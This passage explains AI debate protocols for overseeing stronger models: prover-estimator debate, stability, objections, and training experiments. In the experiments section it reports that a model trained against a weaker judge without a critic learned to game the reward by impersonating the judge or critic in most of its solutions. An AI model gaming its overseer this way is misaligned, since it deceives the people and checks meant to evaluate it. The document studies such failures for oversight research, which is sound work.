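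The difference matters because ρ determines how much training the debaters need. In recursive debate, an opponent who can only guess finds the flaw once in q^d debates, so the average rewards for honesty and dishonesty differ by 1/q^d. In prover-estimator debate, this gap is about 1/ρ^d. With twelve subclaims at each of three levels and ρ = 4, the gap is 1/1,728 in recursive debate and about 1/64 in prover-estimator debate. If the conclusion needs all twelve subclaims to be true, ρ is 12 and the gap in prover-estimator debate is also about 1/1,728.

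The same is true of a long calculation that the prover keeps dividing in half. Both halves must be correct, so ρ = q = 2. A calculation of a million steps needs 20 halvings, and 2²⁰ is about a million, so the debaters would need about as many debates as the calculation has steps.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the debaters get a useful training signal after about ρ^d debates. Noise in the rewards could raise this number. If the subclaims that reach the human check are as uncertain as a coin toss, the last reward has a standard deviation of about 0.5. Reducing the standard error of the average to 1/64 would then take about 1,000 debates, not 64.

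### The corrected definition

The 2025 version of the paper defined stability by limiting the errors in the conditional probabilities of the subclaims, which made its main theorem wrong. The corrected definition limits the errors in their *marginal* probabilities, meaning the probability of each subclaim by itself. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who are now co-authors, found and fixed the mistake.

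The two definitions can give very different results. Suppose 800 of 1,200 studies are favourable, so that the majority disappears if 200 of the favourable ones are flawed. Suppose also that an estimator goes through the studies in order and, given its earlier answers, may never assign more than a 20 percent chance that the next favourable one is flawed. On average, at most 160 would then be flawed, and the chance of reaching 200 would be well below one in a thousand, so the argument looks extremely stable.

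But an estimator can also assign an 80 percent chance to a random group of 200 favourable studies all being flawed at once. Each favourable study then has a 20 percent chance of being flawed, as before, but the chance that the majority disappears is 80 percent. The prover can challenge only the probability for a single study, which is off by just 0.2. The corrected definition includes this possibility, so having many more studies no longer makes the argument more stable.

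### Objections and replies

The main objection is that some correct arguments are unstable. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) summarised the first version online in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. Barnes responded by praising the mathematics, but said that it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She and Christiano had described the difficulty of telling dishonest arguments from honest ones that look the same. A judge can always avoid being fooled by rejecting both, and she didn't think the new protocol solved the original examples.

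Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that the protocol rejects correct but unstable arguments, and say that this errs on the side of safety. The prover needs only one stable argument for a true answer, and training should lead it to find it. In their example of reviewing a computer program, the prover would supply enough tests that the case for the program doesn't depend on any one of them. Because a single false step invalidates a mathematical proof, they suggest having the debaters write proofs in Lean for a computer to check, and reserving debate for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence.

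This would leave out long chains of informal reasoning, which a computer can't check and which may have no stable alternative. Some questions about evidence are also unstable, such as one commenter's example of whether the largest person alive is a man. The answer switches from almost certainly no to almost certainly yes as the estimated chance that a random man is larger than a random woman passes 50 percent.

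Another limitation is that the guarantees hold on average over many questions, so the judge may reward the wrong side in a particular debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that they believed this was unavoidable. In October, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) described a simpler protocol with guarantees that hold even in the worst case, though it is still limited to the same class of stable problems. Honesty is also a *dominant strategy* in this protocol, meaning it is best whatever the opponent does. The paper proves that no protocol can do better on a given problem without further assumptions about human judgments.

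The third difficulty is the amount of computation required. The estimator has to give a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims, and the bound on its computation includes a factor of 2^(3q). This is 64 for two subclaims, 512 for three and about a billion for ten. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that q is a small constant. An argument with few subclaims can still be stable. For example, if a conclusion needs a majority of three subclaims and all three are true, ρ is only 1.5. The computation also grows with 1/η², and η has to be smaller than the difference in reward that the debate is meant to detect, so deep debates need a lot of computation even when each split has few subclaims.

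An earlier protocol that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published in 2024 avoids obfuscation by making the debaters write out the whole argument in steps a human could judge. Prover-estimator debate takes less work than that protocol only if ρ is much smaller than q.

The estimator must also have all the prover's knowledge. In the discussion of the 2025 summary, Irving wrote that the guarantee would fail if the prover were a stronger or very different model, because such a prover could make arguments the estimator can't assess. The human check is also limited by the human's judgment. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites work by Voudouris and colleagues showing that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, though juries with varied members might reduce the risk.

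### Experiments

Most recent experiments use a simpler kind of debate. One system proposes an answer, another criticises it, and a judge rules on the whole answer. Nobody gives probabilities for subclaims, so these experiments test whether an opponent helps a weak judge but not whether the reward scheme works.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The trained model played both proposer and critic, and the critic's reward was 1 minus the proposer's.

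| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems (%) |
|---|---|
| Judge sees only the solution | 72.6 |
| Judge sees the solution and a critique | 74.7 |
| Known correct answers | 77.3 |

Debate closed 45 percent of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on known answers. It had a larger effect later in training. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. Without one, the model learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy fell. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained text in which it posed as the judge or the critic.

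In early trials, the critic wrote long critiques and won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was correct. The researchers stopped this by capping critiques at 150 words or fewer, although a short critique may not be enough to explain a subtle mistake. They also tried having the proposer set out its solution in numbered steps, without a critic. This gave lower accuracy than ordinary solutions and didn't stop the model from fooling the judge.

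The researchers also tested separately whether the critic could find a mistake and whether it could convince the judge of it. The critic learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when trained on known answers, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict. The judge had to rule on the final answer rather than on one disputed step, so even after finding a flaw in the reasoning, it might still have to solve the problem itself. Recursive debate is supposed to spare the judge this work by narrowing the dispute to a single step.

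The research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training in 2026 by generating many solutions and critiques and selecting those that did best with the judge. It used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both debaters and Qwen3.6-35B as the main judge, on 28 questions about programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. On the programming questions, selecting solutions by the judge's opinion alone made them more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic reversed this. Selecting the best critiques as well made almost no difference, so the benefit came from having a critic, not from improving it. With so few questions, the experiment could have missed a small effect. The group hopes to study debates that split a problem recursively.

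Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI system argues for an answer unopposed. In their tests on code, logic and maths, debate was better only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. Their paper *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also describes a 2025 comparison of four oversight games, in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in strength between the overseer and the system. Success rates in all four games fell as the system grew stronger.

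AI judges may also be poor substitutes for human judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* found that debate led human judges to correct their mistakes but didn't lead weaker models to correct theirs. Experiments with AI judges could therefore underestimate how well debate works with human judges.

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes the first attempt to train a prover and an estimator with probabilities on subclaims. The experiments used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and multiple-choice questions about long texts. The prover broke down the claim that a given answer was correct, the estimator gave each subclaim a probability, and the prover chose which subclaim to pursue. Stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, took the place of the human judge.

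Neither system learned much. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent, and its prover's average reward was mostly below zero. With the larger models, the estimator's Brier score still fluctuated widely and the prover's reward stayed near zero. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the estimator gave almost every subclaim a probability near 0.5, even though it could read the text. The prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support.

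Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way models learn, and say that scale alone doesn't explain it. Their experiment can't establish this, because even the largest model was small by the standards of 2026 and trained for only 120 rounds. The experiment also tests the reward scheme only partially. They trained the estimator directly on its Brier score for each subclaim, using the stronger models' verdicts as the truth, whereas in the theory the estimator loses what the prover gains in each round. To save computing power, they kept the debates shallow and the splits small, and they included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws.
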